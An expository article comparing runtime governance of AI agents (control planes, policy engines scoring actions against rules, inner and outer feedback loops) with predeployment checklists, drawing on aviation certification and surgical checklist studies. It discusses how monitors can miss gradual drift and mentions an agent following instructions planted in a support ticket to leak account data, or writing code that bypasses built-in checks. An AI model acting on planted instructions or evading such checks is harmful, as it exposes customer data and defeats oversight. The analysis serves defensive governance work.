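# Runtime feedback systems for governing AI, compared with checklist governance

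## The basic idea of governing an AI system while it runs

Runtime governance means checking a deployed AI system's actions against rules while it runs, and correcting the system or the rules in response to what the checks find. The older and more familiar practice takes place earlier, during design, testing and approval. A review board or compliance team verifies a fixed set of conditions once, using a predeployment checklist, and then releases the system. Advocates of runtime governance want a feedback loop instead, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening in which each result informs the next decision.

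Governing an AI system while it runs means setting rules for it, observing its behavior, and correcting it when it breaks the rules. People may do all of this work, or software may do part of it faster than any person could.

### Agents, tools and execution paths

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which are built around a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it only produces text, so developers let it act by connecting it to tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and the inputs, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. The software returns the result to the model as more text, and the model chooses its next step.

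*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and carries out a sequence of actions. A language model chooses the actions, their order and their number while the agent runs. The paper calls this sequence an execution path. In its customer service example, the agent opens a ticket, finds the relevant account, writes an answer, checks the answer against a policy and sends it. Two of the paper's three authors work at Kyvvu, a company that develops a runtime governance product.

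An agent given the same task twice may take different paths, because the model's outputs vary from run to run. Kaptein and colleagues report paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Earlier steps also shape later ones, because whatever the agent read in step two is part of the text the model works from in step nine.

A constraint is a rule that an action, or a sequence of actions, must satisfy. "No refund above 200 euros without a manager's approval" constrains one kind of action, though checking it still requires knowing whether the approval came first. Other constraints apply to sequences. An agent does nothing wrong by reading a confidential database or by emailing an outside address, but if it reads the database and then sends the email, it may have leaked the data. Kaptein and colleagues build a formal framework around constraints on sequences.

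### Separating execution from authority

*Control Planes for Autonomous AI* (Raj, 2026), published in February in O'Reilly Radar, a technology publisher's online magazine, makes the general case for moving governance into the running system. Varun Raj is an engineering executive who has designed and operated large cloud and AI platforms for nearly two decades, according to the author's note in *Dispatches from O'Reilly* on the Stack Overflow blog. He writes as a practitioner and reports no measurements to support his argument.

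For most of the past decade, Raj writes, organisations could govern AI from outside by writing policies, approving models and auditing the results afterwards. This mostly worked while systems only made predictions or recommendations on demand. An agent repeatedly acts on its own output, and by the time an outside review finds a problem, the agent has already taken further actions. Organisations have responded piecemeal. Security teams tighten access, compliance teams lengthen their checklists, platform teams add logging, and product teams add instructions to the prompt. In Raj's account, each measure helps a little, but no team can explain why the system as a whole did what it did.

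Raj's remedy is to separate execution from authority. Execution covers the agent's work of running the model, retrieving documents, updating memory and calling tools. Authority covers evaluating policy, assessing risk, granting permissions and intervening. Raj argues that developers have mixed the two in most current applications. He would put authority into a separate component, the control plane, which evaluates policy and risk continuously during execution.

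The control plane receives signals, which are measurements taken during execution. Raj names four: falling confidence, crossings of a policy boundary, drift in what the agent retrieves, and patterns of escalating action. In response, the control plane can slow the agent down, interrupt it, pass the case to a person, or change the agent's constraints. Raj insists that the control plane must be able to intervene, since seeing a problem after it has occurred does not stop it recurring.

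He also claims that monitoring outputs shows what happened, while the control plane's records show why it was allowed to happen. The second claim is true in a limited sense. A good record would contain the rule in force, the facts the checker had and the decision it reached, but it would not explain why the model proposed the action.

"Control plane" is a term from computer networking. A router, which passes data between networks, looks up each arriving packet's destination in a table and sends the packet out on the right line. Engineers call this part of the router the data plane. The control plane works out what the table should contain, based on which lines are up and what the operator's policies are. Raj writes that the two were tightly coupled in early networks, and that this became unmanageable as networks grew. Once engineers had separated them, operators could change policy without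 touching the handling of traffic, and they could diagnose failures. He sees a second precedent in cloud computing, where identity, quotas and scheduling moved out of individual applications into shared control systems.

The networking analogy supports separating control from execution much better than it supports having the control plane judge conduct. It explains why a rule that applies to fifty agents should live in one place, where somebody can inspect it and change it once. But a network's control plane mostly fills in tables beforehand, and the data plane applies them by mechanical lookup. Raj's control plane has to watch conduct and judge it, and no table can show whether an agent has begun to stray from the intent of a refund policy. A second article by Raj, *Fast Paths and Slow Paths* (2026), comes closer to the networking model. In it, most steps run within permissions granted in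 advance, and only a few wait for a decision.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes much the same architecture for agents that act in the physical world. A "runtime governance layer" sits between what the agent intends and what the machine does. The layer decides whether a proposed action may proceed, under what conditions, and with what monitoring. To decide, it tracks the policies in force, the current environment and who holds authority in it, incoming observations, and any approvals, interruptions or reversals so far.

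Writers use the phrase "governance inside the system" to mean different things. The IAPP's *Governing AI that actually listens*, a trade article, places the decision inside the deployed agent. An insulin-delivery system, for instance, would carry rules that suppress a risky dose and alert the clinician. Raj wants the control plane to run alongside the agent, at the same pace, but outside the application's logic. Kaptein and colleagues prefer some separation because an agent that can write and run code could in principle write code that bypasses checks built into it. Even without that danger, they add, nobody can audit or update such checks independently of the agent. They class built-in checks as self-regulation, which is useful but falls short of governance.

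### The control loop

The cycle of signals and interventions comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and in particular from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who described in 1956 how a "regulator" keeps a system within acceptable bounds. The regulator detects disturbances to the system through sensors, selects a response, and carries it out through what Ashby called effectors. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, restate this in plainer words as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Their subject is wider than runtime governance. They define being in control of anything, whether for a person, a company or humanity, as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A working control loop is one of their four requirements for being in control.

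A simple example is a thermostat in an office that should stay within two degrees of 20°C. If the sensor reads 17.5°C, the thermostat compares the reading with the lower limit of 18°C and switches the heating on. A few minutes later the sensor reads 18.4°C, which reflects both the weather outside and the heating the thermostat switched on. The arrangement is a loop because each reading includes the effect of the last intervention. Doing nothing also counts as a decision, and the loop continues.

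A feedback loop can have all its parts and still fail. In a blizzard, a weak heater may run at full power while the room keeps cooling. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless however powerful the boiler. Chin and colleagues treat both as failures of what Ashby called requisite variety. The regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to match the disturbances it faces, and must respond often enough. They add a condition on the deciding step, from a theorem Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970: a good regulator must have a model of what it regulates, because otherwise it cannot predict what its interventions will do.

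For an AI agent, sensing means recording the steps on the execution path, deciding means comparing a proposed step with the constraints, and intervening might mean withholding a tool or stopping the run. The same conditions apply. A control plane that can only shut the agent down is like a heating system with a single setting, and one that reads the logs each Friday is like a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year. Measurement is harder for an agent, however. Temperature is a single number that anyone can check on a thermometer, but two competent supervisors may disagree about whether an agent's answer was faithful to company policy, so the loop needs a measurable stand-in for faithfulness.

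### Inner loop and outer loop

A thermostat holds a room at 20°C, but people choose that temperature and change it if the staff complain or the heating bill is too high. Chin and colleagues make the same distinction between pursuing a goal and setting it. They say the people who set the goal are in control only if they can also reset it when it has become unattainable or has stopped serving its purpose.

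Runtime governance needs two feedback loops that run at different speeds. The inner loop judges and corrects single actions or runs within seconds or less. The outer loop uses the inner loop's records to revise the rules, thresholds and permissions, which may take days or months. For example, the inner loop works correctly when it refuses a refund that exceeds a set limit. But if it has refused four hundred such refunds this month and managers then approved nearly all of them, the limit is probably wrong, and the outer loop is needed to change it. Chris Argyris, a theorist of organisations, drew a similar distinction for people in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*. In single-loop learning, people find and fix an error; in double-loop learning, they also examine the assumptions that led to it.

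The runtime proposals include an outer loop, though they discuss it less. In Raj's second article, continuous observation leads to updated constraints, which then shape later execution. Kaptein and colleagues would compile profiles of how each agent behaves over many runs and use them in design decisions.

Who should run the outer loop is more disputed. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a post on the blog of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked on financial and messaging systems, proposes "autonomic governance". He found review too slow, because every new algorithm on his team's platform, which delivered two million messages a second across 47 markets, set off weeks of legal and compliance review. He wants systems to enforce policies without a human in between and to adjust their own governance strategies as risks and market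 conditions change. A reader commented that governance "requires separation of powers", and that Chandel had handed it to the thing being governed. Chandel replied that people would define the rules and software would execute them, with anything high-stakes going to a person. That is a good answer for the inner loop, but a system that adjusts its own governance strategies is doing outer-loop work, and there most of the reader's objection still stands.

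### A support agent with out-of-date documents

Raj illustrates the need for such loops with a story about a customer-support agent. He presents it as a failure that should sound familiar and names no company, so it is not a reported case.

The agent works across a billing system, a set of policy documents and a database of customer records. It looks up policies in an index, a copy of the documents arranged for quick retrieval, which has to be updated whenever a document changes. Over several months the company revises its policies, and some of the new versions reach the index late. The agent still reasons coherently from the text it retrieves, but more and more of its decisions follow rules the company has replaced. In Raj's account, no single action violates policy outright, and the performance figures stay level while customers slowly become less satisfied.

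Eventually an audit flags an action as noncompliant. The logs show what the agent did, but the team cannot reconstruct which documents influenced which decisions, when those documents were last updated, or why the agent's choices looked valid at the time. Raj concludes that a feedback loop was missing, and that a control plane would have revealed the drift early, when it was still easy to intervene.

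Whether it would have done so depends on what the control plane measures. A checker that compared each action with the same stale index would have passed every one for months. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own scheme. When an agent's behaviour shifts gradually, each step can stay below the threshold for intervention while the total deviation becomes large. To catch the fault in Raj's story, the inner loop would need independent information, such as the date of each policy's current version, to compare with the version the agent had retrieved. It could then withhold the old document or send the case to a member of staff. The outer loop would detect that such mismatches keep occurring and get the indexing fixed.

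Even a loop with the right signal slows the agent down. In the first article, Raj asks how much delay is acceptable while the control plane evaluates policy, and in the second he warns that delays compound when an agent reasons in many steps. If each check takes half a second and a billing dispute takes forty steps, the customer waits an extra twenty seconds. It is an open question whether the loop can be fast enough to stop a bad action without making the agent too slow to use.

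The same article warns of false positives, which are interventions that block harmless behaviour even though it broke no rule. For example, a date check on policy documents would stop the support agent whenever somebody had corrected a spelling mistake in one of them. If such stops happen too often, staff may begin to work around the loop.

The control plane is also software, and every agent under it depends on it. Raj calls it a potential single point of failure. If it goes down, or if its list of current policies is out of date, it may fail to correct the agents properly.

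## How a feedback loop differs from a predeployment checklist

*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a bank's predeployment checklist for a model that decides whether to raise customers' credit limits. The analytics team first writes a model card, which covers the quality of the training data, how scores near the threshold turn into decisions, and tests for discrimination against particular groups of customers. The model goes live only after an independent model-risk unit has reviewed the card and internal audit has confirmed that the team followed the steps.

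A feedback loop, by contrast, keeps measuring the system after release and can change it. Because each measurement reflects the last intervention, the loop can also correct its own errors.

| | Predeployment checklist | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| When evidence arrives | Before release, from tests and documents | During operation, at every step or run |
| Object of judgement | A model or a configuration | An action or an execution path; in the outer loop, the rules themselves |
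| Power to change the system | Until release: reviewers can delay it or demand changes | From release onwards: the loop can alter or stop a run |
| Who acts | Reviewers and the manager who signs | Mostly software in the inner loop, mostly people in the outer loop |
| Record | A dated approval with its test results | A running log of signals, decisions and interventions |

In practice, a feedback loop and a checklist differ mainly in their power to change the system. A failed checklist item can keep a product off the market, which no runtime check can do, but the checklist loses that power at release. If the company changes its refund policy a month later, the signed checklist still describes the system under the old policy.

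Reviewers who approve a configuration predict how it will behave in cases they have not seen. A runtime check evaluates one case and can use facts that did not exist before release, such as how much the company has already refunded this customer today. Some rules about sequences of actions depend entirely on such facts.

An investigator can use the predeployment approval to find out which tests a version passed and who accepted the results, but she needs the runtime log to reconstruct a single decision.

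### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies often use "human oversight" to cover all of this, including both a signature and an emergency stop. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviewed how management scholars and AI researchers use "oversight" and "control", found the terms muddled, and proposed a distinction. Control is operational and works before the event or in real time, through means such as a programmed limit, a sandbox (a sealed environment in which software runs), or an operator who can shut the system down. Oversight either works after the event or is part of management and policy. It is meant to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people a reason to prevent the next failure.

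On this division, the inner loop is control and the outer loop is mostly oversight. Manheim and Homewood come close to saying this when they argue that any feedback mechanism in a deployed system is either something developers built in beforehand or a later modification triggered by an oversight decision. The predeployment checklist falls under oversight, because they class audits before release and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as preventive oversight. They add that such oversight ultimately requires control. Finding a defect prevents nothing until somebody fixes it or holds back the release.

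Whether a mechanism counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the line, or treat the line and inspector as a single system that controls its own output. The same two descriptions apply to an agent and its control plane. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management but want the company to document which method it uses against which risk, and how that method can fail.

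With these terms it is easier to tell a feedback loop from its neighbours:

- **Periodic audit** examines past records on set dates and reports on them. It is oversight, and it forms part of a loop only if somebody changes the system or its rules because of the report.
- **Passive monitoring** records and displays what a system does. It supplies the sensing and leaves out the intervention.
- **Access control** decides whether a given user or program may reach a given resource. It usually applies permissions that an administrator wrote in advance, so the agent's conduct so far makes no difference to the answer. A loop can use access control as its means of intervening, by withdrawing a permission halfway through a run.
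- **Human oversight**, in the everyday sense, tells us that a person is involved and little else. The person may decide within the loop, read its logs a month later, or approve whatever the computer has already settled. Manheim and Homewood warn that the last arrangement provides only "a veneer of human oversight".

### Four borderline cases

A company that reruns its release checklist every Monday has a periodic audit. If failed items lead to changes, and the next Monday's check shows whether the changes worked, it also has a slow feedback loop. This can serve as an outer loop but is too slow to be an inner loop, because a breach that begins at a random moment goes on average three and a half days before the next check.

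A filter that nobody revises can work as a checklist or as part of a feedback loop, depending on the system it checks. Suppose it blocks outgoing messages that contain a payment card number. With a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the filter checks each message separately, so it works as a small checklist applied to every message. With an agent, the refusal goes back to the model as text, the model tries something else, and the filter checks the new attempt. This is a feedback loop within a single run, though only the agent adapts. There is still no outer loop to revise the filter, so if it also blocks sixteen-digit order numbers, it will keep doing so, and its rules will become outdated just as an old approval does.

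A dashboard that nobody has authority to act on provides only monitoring. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure for supervision in general, which is coverage times detection times remediation. If a dashboard covers 95% of runs and reveals 80% of the breaches in them, but nobody may intervene, the product is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0 = 0. Letting a shift supervisor remedy half of the breaches she sees would raise it to 0.38.

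In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to 1% of users, studies the results, and then decides whether to extend it to 10% and later to everyone. Each decision depends on a list of conditions, but the evidence comes from actual use, and the developer can withdraw the version if the results are bad. A staged release is therefore a feedback loop with very few cycles. Because the developer evaluates whole versions, this loop will not stop a single bad action. It also ends once every user has the new version, unless the developer keeps monitoring that version and can still withdraw it.

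### Rushby's runtime certification

Well before there were AI agents built on language models, John Rushby argued for doing part of the assurance while a system is in operation. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, worked on critical software, especially for aircraft. Certification in that field is a judgement that deploying a given system in a given setting will not pose unacceptable risks. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) points out that engineers make this judgement at design time, assuming that the system is fixed and that they can anticipate and counter in advance every circumstance it will meet.

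Rushby also showed how little of the judgement can rest on testing alone. The usual target for a catastrophic failure in an airborne system is a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. One derivation starts from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours. If each of ten systems has ten ways to fail catastrophically, and none of these hundred failures should occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. But for systems that depend heavily on software, Rushby estimated that failure probabilities can be measured accurately only down to about 10⁻³. The rest of the confidence has to come from the way engineers built the software and from argument.

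Tests of an AI agent have the same difficulty. If an agent completes 1,000 independent test tasks without a breach, the 95% upper limit on its true breach rate is about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate that high would mean about 30 breaches daily. This limit also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Manheim and Homewood add that testers working before release fail to anticipate some failures, concentrate on those that are easy to test for, and have to start again as models improve.

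In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) discussed systems that settle part of their design while running. His main example was software that tries to keep an aircraft under control after major structural damage. Engineers cannot examine the software's response beforehand because it has to adapt to the damage. Lanzolla and colleagues note that many generative models do not learn during use. An AI agent is still adaptive in a similar way, because the model puts together a new execution path for each task.

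Rushby did not propose simply adding monitors. He wanted them inside an assurance case, a document that sets out the claims about a system's safety, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. Conventional certification standards mainly prescribe the evidence and leave the claims and the argument implicit. In its most formal version, an assurance case consists of theorems of the form

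A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that, given assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, one can prove that the system design S meets the requirement R. Writing the argument out in this way forces the assumptions into the open, and software can then check some of them during operation. For the support agent in Raj's story, one assumption would be that the index holds the current version of every policy. The proof would remain valid after the documents went stale, but one of its premises would be false, and a monitor could detect that.

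Some assumptions are too hard to check directly. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly after a unit supplying air data restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure had assumed that at most one would be faulty, and it is often impossible to tell which component has failed. For such cases Rushby suggested anomaly detection, in which a monitor learns how the software behaved in tests and raises an alarm when it behaves differently. An alarm may indicate a fault or only an untested situation, so he thought that logging it would sometimes be the best response.

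A third kind of monitor would watch the safety claims themselves, and so catch faults in the specification. In another incident in 2005, an Airbus A340 lost two engines over Europe because their tanks had run dry while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer issued correct commands but could not transmit them, and the backup did not take over. A rule based on the safety of the whole aircraft, such as a minimum fuel level in the tanks that feed the engines, would have exposed the problem. Checking the computer against its own detailed requirements would not have, because those requirements were at fault.

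Rushby also made clear that an intervention can be worse than the fault. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from a violent upset when a built-in check for bad data rejected the aircraft's roll rate, more than 40 degrees a second, as implausible. The roll rate was real, but the check reset the display system, and the screens went blank when the pilots most needed them.

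Rushby did not want runtime methods to replace assurance before deployment. He wrote that traditional methods had become so effective that accidents seldom happened under conditions engineers had planned for, so attention had turned to unplanned conditions. Companies that deploy AI agents cannot show a comparable record, so they need runtime checks more than the aircraft industry did. They also have less to base those checks on. Rushby's monitors check properties taken from a worked-out assurance case, and a company that has never written one for its agent has to guess what to monitor.

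### What checklists achieved in surgery

The best evidence on checklists comes from operating theatres. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Teams repeat it for every patient and complete one part at the end of the work, unlike a predeployment checklist in software. The surgical studies are therefore evidence about how fixed lists work in general, and only indirectly about approving an AI system.

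*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may account for some of the improvement. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, complications fell clearly, but the fall in deaths, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been due to chance.

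A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications. It used health records from 101 hospitals in the province, where the health ministry had begun to require public reports on checklist use. The study compared 109,341 operations from the three months before the checklist was introduced with 106,370 from the three months after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist may therefore have had a modest benefit, but the result is hard to reconcile with anything like the halving of deaths in the earlier study.

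The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Urbach and colleagues doubted that these figures reflected careful use. They cited a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it, though the authors thought selection explained much of this, since teams may skip items when a case is already going badly. They also noted that Ontario had not required team training, and that staff in the 2009 study may have performed better because they knew researchers were watching.

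They also noted that nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, then reported one from two Norwegian hospitals. It used a stepped wedge design, in which groups of staff switch to the checklist one after another in random order, and those still waiting serve as controls. Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4%, and patients went home 0.8 days sooner. The effect on deaths was less clear. This trial is the strongest evidence that the checklist can work, but it covered only two hospitals in one country.

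The three studies counted complications differently. The Ontario rate before the checklist was about a fifth of the Norwegian one, perhaps partly because administrative records miss many complications and most of the Ontario operations were day cases. This could have hidden some improvement in complications, but it would not explain the result for deaths, which administrative records capture well.

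Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect completion of a surgical checklist but little measurable benefit, and a company that relies on a release checklist could see the same result. The Ontario findings are weaker support for runtime governance than they might appear. Haynes and colleagues, who reported striking results with a checklist, had placed a full-time data collector in each hospital, measured complications, and told local investigators where their hospital was falling short before introducing the list. They also adapted it to each hospital's way of working. Their hospitals therefore had something close to an outer feedback loop around the checklist, whereas Ontario's ministry collected figures on whether teams had used it. None of the studies tested the checklist against feedback, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it points towards combining the two.

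### Alternative or complement

Advocates of runtime governance often present it as an alternative to approval in advance, and for individual conditions it can be. If software reliably blocks every refund above 200 euros that lacks a manager's approval, reviewers only need to know that the block works and no longer have to predict from tests whether the agent will respect the limit. A company like the one Chandel describes, where every new algorithm goes through weeks of review, could save a good deal of time by moving such conditions from the checklist into the feedback loop.

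For governance as a whole, the idea that feedback loops complement predeployment checklists fits the evidence better than the idea that they replace them. The companies in Lanzolla and colleagues' study use both. When a bank introduced new lending models for mid-sized businesses, its risk team ran 100 existing client files through each model and compared the recommendations with those of the staff who knew the clients. The bank approved a model only once it understood the disagreements, and it continued the sample reviews after launch. At the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, surveillance software can raise hundreds of alerts a second about suspicious trading. Staff decide which alerts reflect real manipulation, and developers use their findings to reset the thresholds, although surges of alerts can still overwhelm the teams.

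Lanzolla and colleagues conclude that systems that learn in operation still need the baseline safeguards, plus checks on outcomes. They draw on interviews and company documents from 2022 to 2025, mostly from finance. This evidence shows how large firms say they combine the two methods, but does not compare them with firms that use only one.

Predeployment checks are also worth keeping because a feedback loop learns from a system that is already in use. A loop therefore suits harms that people can notice in time and undo. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can recall confidential records once they have been emailed to a stranger. Manheim and Homewood also warn that supervision fails when harm happens faster than the supervisor can react. For harms that are irreversible or too fast to stop, a check before release may be the only one that comes early enough.

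A feedback loop can also fail when the use of a system changes. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take the wheel in heavy rain. The plan fails once parents start sending their children to school in the car, even though the software still works as it did when it was approved. A runtime monitor might detect the rain and call for a driver, but a nine-year-old passenger can't take over. Someone has to check whether the original checklist's assumptions still hold.

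The release checklist should include checks of the runtime loop. Before deployment, the company should verify that the monitor receives its signals, that a stop command reaches the agent, and that the fallback is safe. If the company doesn't test the stop command, it won't know whether the command works until an emergency.

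## Which rules can only be checked during operation

A reviewer can confirm before release that an AI agent has a registered owner and a documented purpose. She cannot confirm that the agent will never read a confidential file and then email a supplier. From cases like this, Kaptein and colleagues conclude that a company can enforce some rules only at runtime. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some violations belong to a sequence of actions and to no single action within it.
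2. An agent chooses its sequence of actions while it runs, so nobody can inspect the sequence beforehand.
3. Instructions in a prompt make forbidden sequences less likely but cannot stop one.
4. Permissions can stop an action but ignore what the agent did earlier.
5. Rules about sequences therefore need a check at runtime that takes the path so far into account.

In one scenario, a customer service agent opens a support ticket in which an outsider has planted instructions, follows them, and discloses account data. Opening tickets and answering questions about accounts are both part of its job, so a check on either step alone would find nothing wrong. Content filters have the same weakness. They can detect a social security number in an outgoing email, but not that the agent read a restricted database four steps earlier.

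An agent whose prompt forbids sending customer data without approval will send it less often, but the prompt can't stop the message if the model tries to send it anyway. A person who must approve each message before it goes out can stop it. However, a manager who sees only the draft email can't tell what the agent has read unless another component records the agent's earlier steps and shows them to her.

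The premise about permissions is the weakest. Kaptein and colleagues limit it to "most implementations", and permissions that depend on history are much older than AI agents. Under a Chinese Wall rule, a consultant may open the files of either of two competing clients, but opening one client's files blocks access to the other's. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker list this rule in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) among the policies that simple monitors had already enforced. Such rules don't refute the conclusion, because a system must record what each user has opened to apply them, and that is a runtime check.

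### A score for each proposed action

Kaptein and colleagues turn each rule into a function, which a "policy engine" evaluates before the agent acts:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity with its registered details, P_i is the execution path up to step i, s* is the action the agent proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents. The result is a violation score, interpreted as the probability that the action would break rule j.

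An ordinary permission is a function of this kind that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 for a permitted type and 1 for any other. Their rule against data leaks also uses what the agent has already read. It relies on every data source having a sensitivity label, and it scores any external message by the highest sensitivity the agent has touched so far, divided by the top of the scale. On a scale up to 5, an external email scores 0.4 if the agent has read level-2 data and 0 if it has read nothing sensitive. The engine keeps a few running values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level so far and whether a person has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path.

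They require the function to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same score and an auditor can reproduce a decision later. This rules out the popular method of using one language model to judge another inside the function. A judging model can still be used, but its verdict becomes another step in the path, and a fixed rule acts on it. The auditor could then reproduce how the rule handled the verdict, but not necessarily the verdict itself.

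Of the paper's eight example policies, three depend only on the agent's registration, not on its path: its definition must not have changed, its documentation must be complete, and it must run within permitted hours. The engine can check these once, before the task starts, though one check may not be enough for the rule on permitted hours. An agent that may work until 17:00 would pass at 16:55 and might still be running at 18:00.

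For the other five policies, the engine can prevent violations, rather than just record them, only if it evaluates each action before the agent carries it out. However, Kaptein and colleagues note that a company using another firm's agents may receive logs but have no way to intercept actions.

### The information barrier

A clear example is a financial institution that has to keep its advisory side, which knows about pending deals, separate from its trading side. Each side has its own agent. The advisory agent reads data on a pending deal and later delegates a task to the trading agent, whose answer may contain related information. Each agent stays within its permissions, but the exchange combines information that the barrier between the two sides should keep separate.

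The engine prevents this using the shared record Σ. When the advisory agent opens the deal data, the engine adds a tag for that side of the barrier. When the same agent proposes an action that involves the trading side, the function finds the tag and returns 1, so the engine can refuse the delegation before the trading agent receives it.

In this simple version, the advisory agent's own path would be enough, because it includes the step where the agent read the data. The shared record is needed when the data arrive indirectly. Suppose the advisory agent asks a research agent for a summary, and the research agent reads the deal file to write it. The advisory agent's path then contains only a request and a reply, so the engine has to carry the tag over from the research agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues hold that at least sensitivity levels and barrier tags should pass between agents in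 this way, but they leave open what else should.

They illustrate the framework with an engine from Kyvvu, which employs two of them, but report no experiments. It is therefore unknown how many real violations such an engine would stop, or how much harmless work it would also stop.

### Combining the scores

An action may fall under many rules at once, so the engine combines their scores into one:

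v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

The product is the chance that the action breaks none of the rules, and v is the chance that it breaks at least one. This is correct only if the rules are independent, so that breaking one doesn't change the chance of breaking another. If twenty policies each return 0.02, the formula gives 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. But if all twenty are reacting to the same event, such as one suspicious attachment, the action breaks all of them or none, and the true probability is 0.02. If an action could never break two of the rules at once, the true probability would be 0.40.

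Kaptein and colleagues write that the combined score always lies between 0 and 1 and "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies. The first claim is true, and the formula is better than simple addition, which would give 2.0 for a hundred policies that each score 0.02. But the formula still gives 0.87 for those hundred policies, so the score does grow with their number, and the team considers sets of tens to low hundreds typical. Later in the paper they correctly concede that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would have blocked. They advise companies to run a new policy without enforcement at first and log what it would have done.

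Rules that return only 0 or 1 avoid this problem, because a 0 leaves the product unchanged and a single 1 makes the combined score 1. Six of the eight example policies are of this kind. The other two, which can combine oddly, are the leak score and a score meant to stop runaway tasks, which rises steadily with the number of steps until it reaches 1 at a set maximum. An agent that has read level-2 data and wants to send an email at step 30 of 100 scores 0.4 on the first and 0.3 on the second, so v = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. The length of the task has raised the score from 0.4 to 0.58, although it is not evidence of whether the email leaks data. Neither policy's score is a measured probability, and Kyvvu's engine currently treats its scores as indications of severity.

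The company also tries to keep the expected sum of final violation scores at or below a company-wide risk budget, B, while maximising the total value of its agents' tasks. It needs both aims because an engine that blocked every task would meet any budget but achieve nothing. A budget of 0.1 means that the company tolerates, on average, a tenth of a violating task among those running at any moment. That allows an average final score of 0.01 with ten tasks running but only 0.0001 with a thousand, so a company that adds agents must either raise the budget or enforce its rules more strictly.

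The budget can also miss violations that occur before a task's last step. It counts only the score at the last step, which is the probability that the action proposed there breaks a rule. If an agent leaks a file at step six and closes the ticket at step seven, the last step may well score 0. The budget then misses the leak, unless the rules are written to carry earlier violations forward.

### Enforcing the same rules before release

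Some policies that depend on earlier steps can be enforced before release, so Kaptein and colleagues' claim that they can only be enforced at runtime is too strong if taken literally. Suppose an agent may read a customer database and send external email. The company can rule out leaks by email if it withdraws either permission before release. The agent then can't take both steps, so nobody has to keep track of what it has already done. But it also can't send an outside auditor the figures she has asked for.

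The choice is therefore mostly about cost. Imagine that the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, of which 50 need permission both to read restricted records and to send external email. In 10 of these, the agent reads the records before it sends an email, and in 2 of those 10 the email would leak them. Withdrawing either permission prevents both leaks but loses all 50 tasks. Blocking external email at runtime once the agent has read restricted records also prevents both leaks but loses only 10 tasks. Whether the 40 tasks saved are worth the expense of a runtime engine depends on what they are. If there were only two or three a day, it would probably be cheaper to give them to a member of staff.

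Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), mathematically compared checking ordinary programs before they run with monitoring them during the run. A monitor can enforce nearly every rule that a check can decide beforehand, but the reverse isn't true. When a check can't decide a rule, it can at best enforce a stricter one that rejects some acceptable programs. For instance, no check can decide for every program whether it will eventually finish. A check can accept only programs that finish within 100 steps, but it then rejects good programs that need 101. The same limit applies to rules about withdrawing a permission.

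Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement sound if it lets no violation through, and transparent if it leaves permitted runs unchanged. A company can often achieve sound enforcement at design time. But if it also wants to leave its agents free to do everything harmless, it usually has to check their sequence of actions as they work.

Hamlen and colleagues point out that checking a program before it runs doesn't slow it down and finds problems before any work has begun. A monitor may find a problem halfway through the run, when somebody has to undo what the program has already done.

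### What a monitor can enforce

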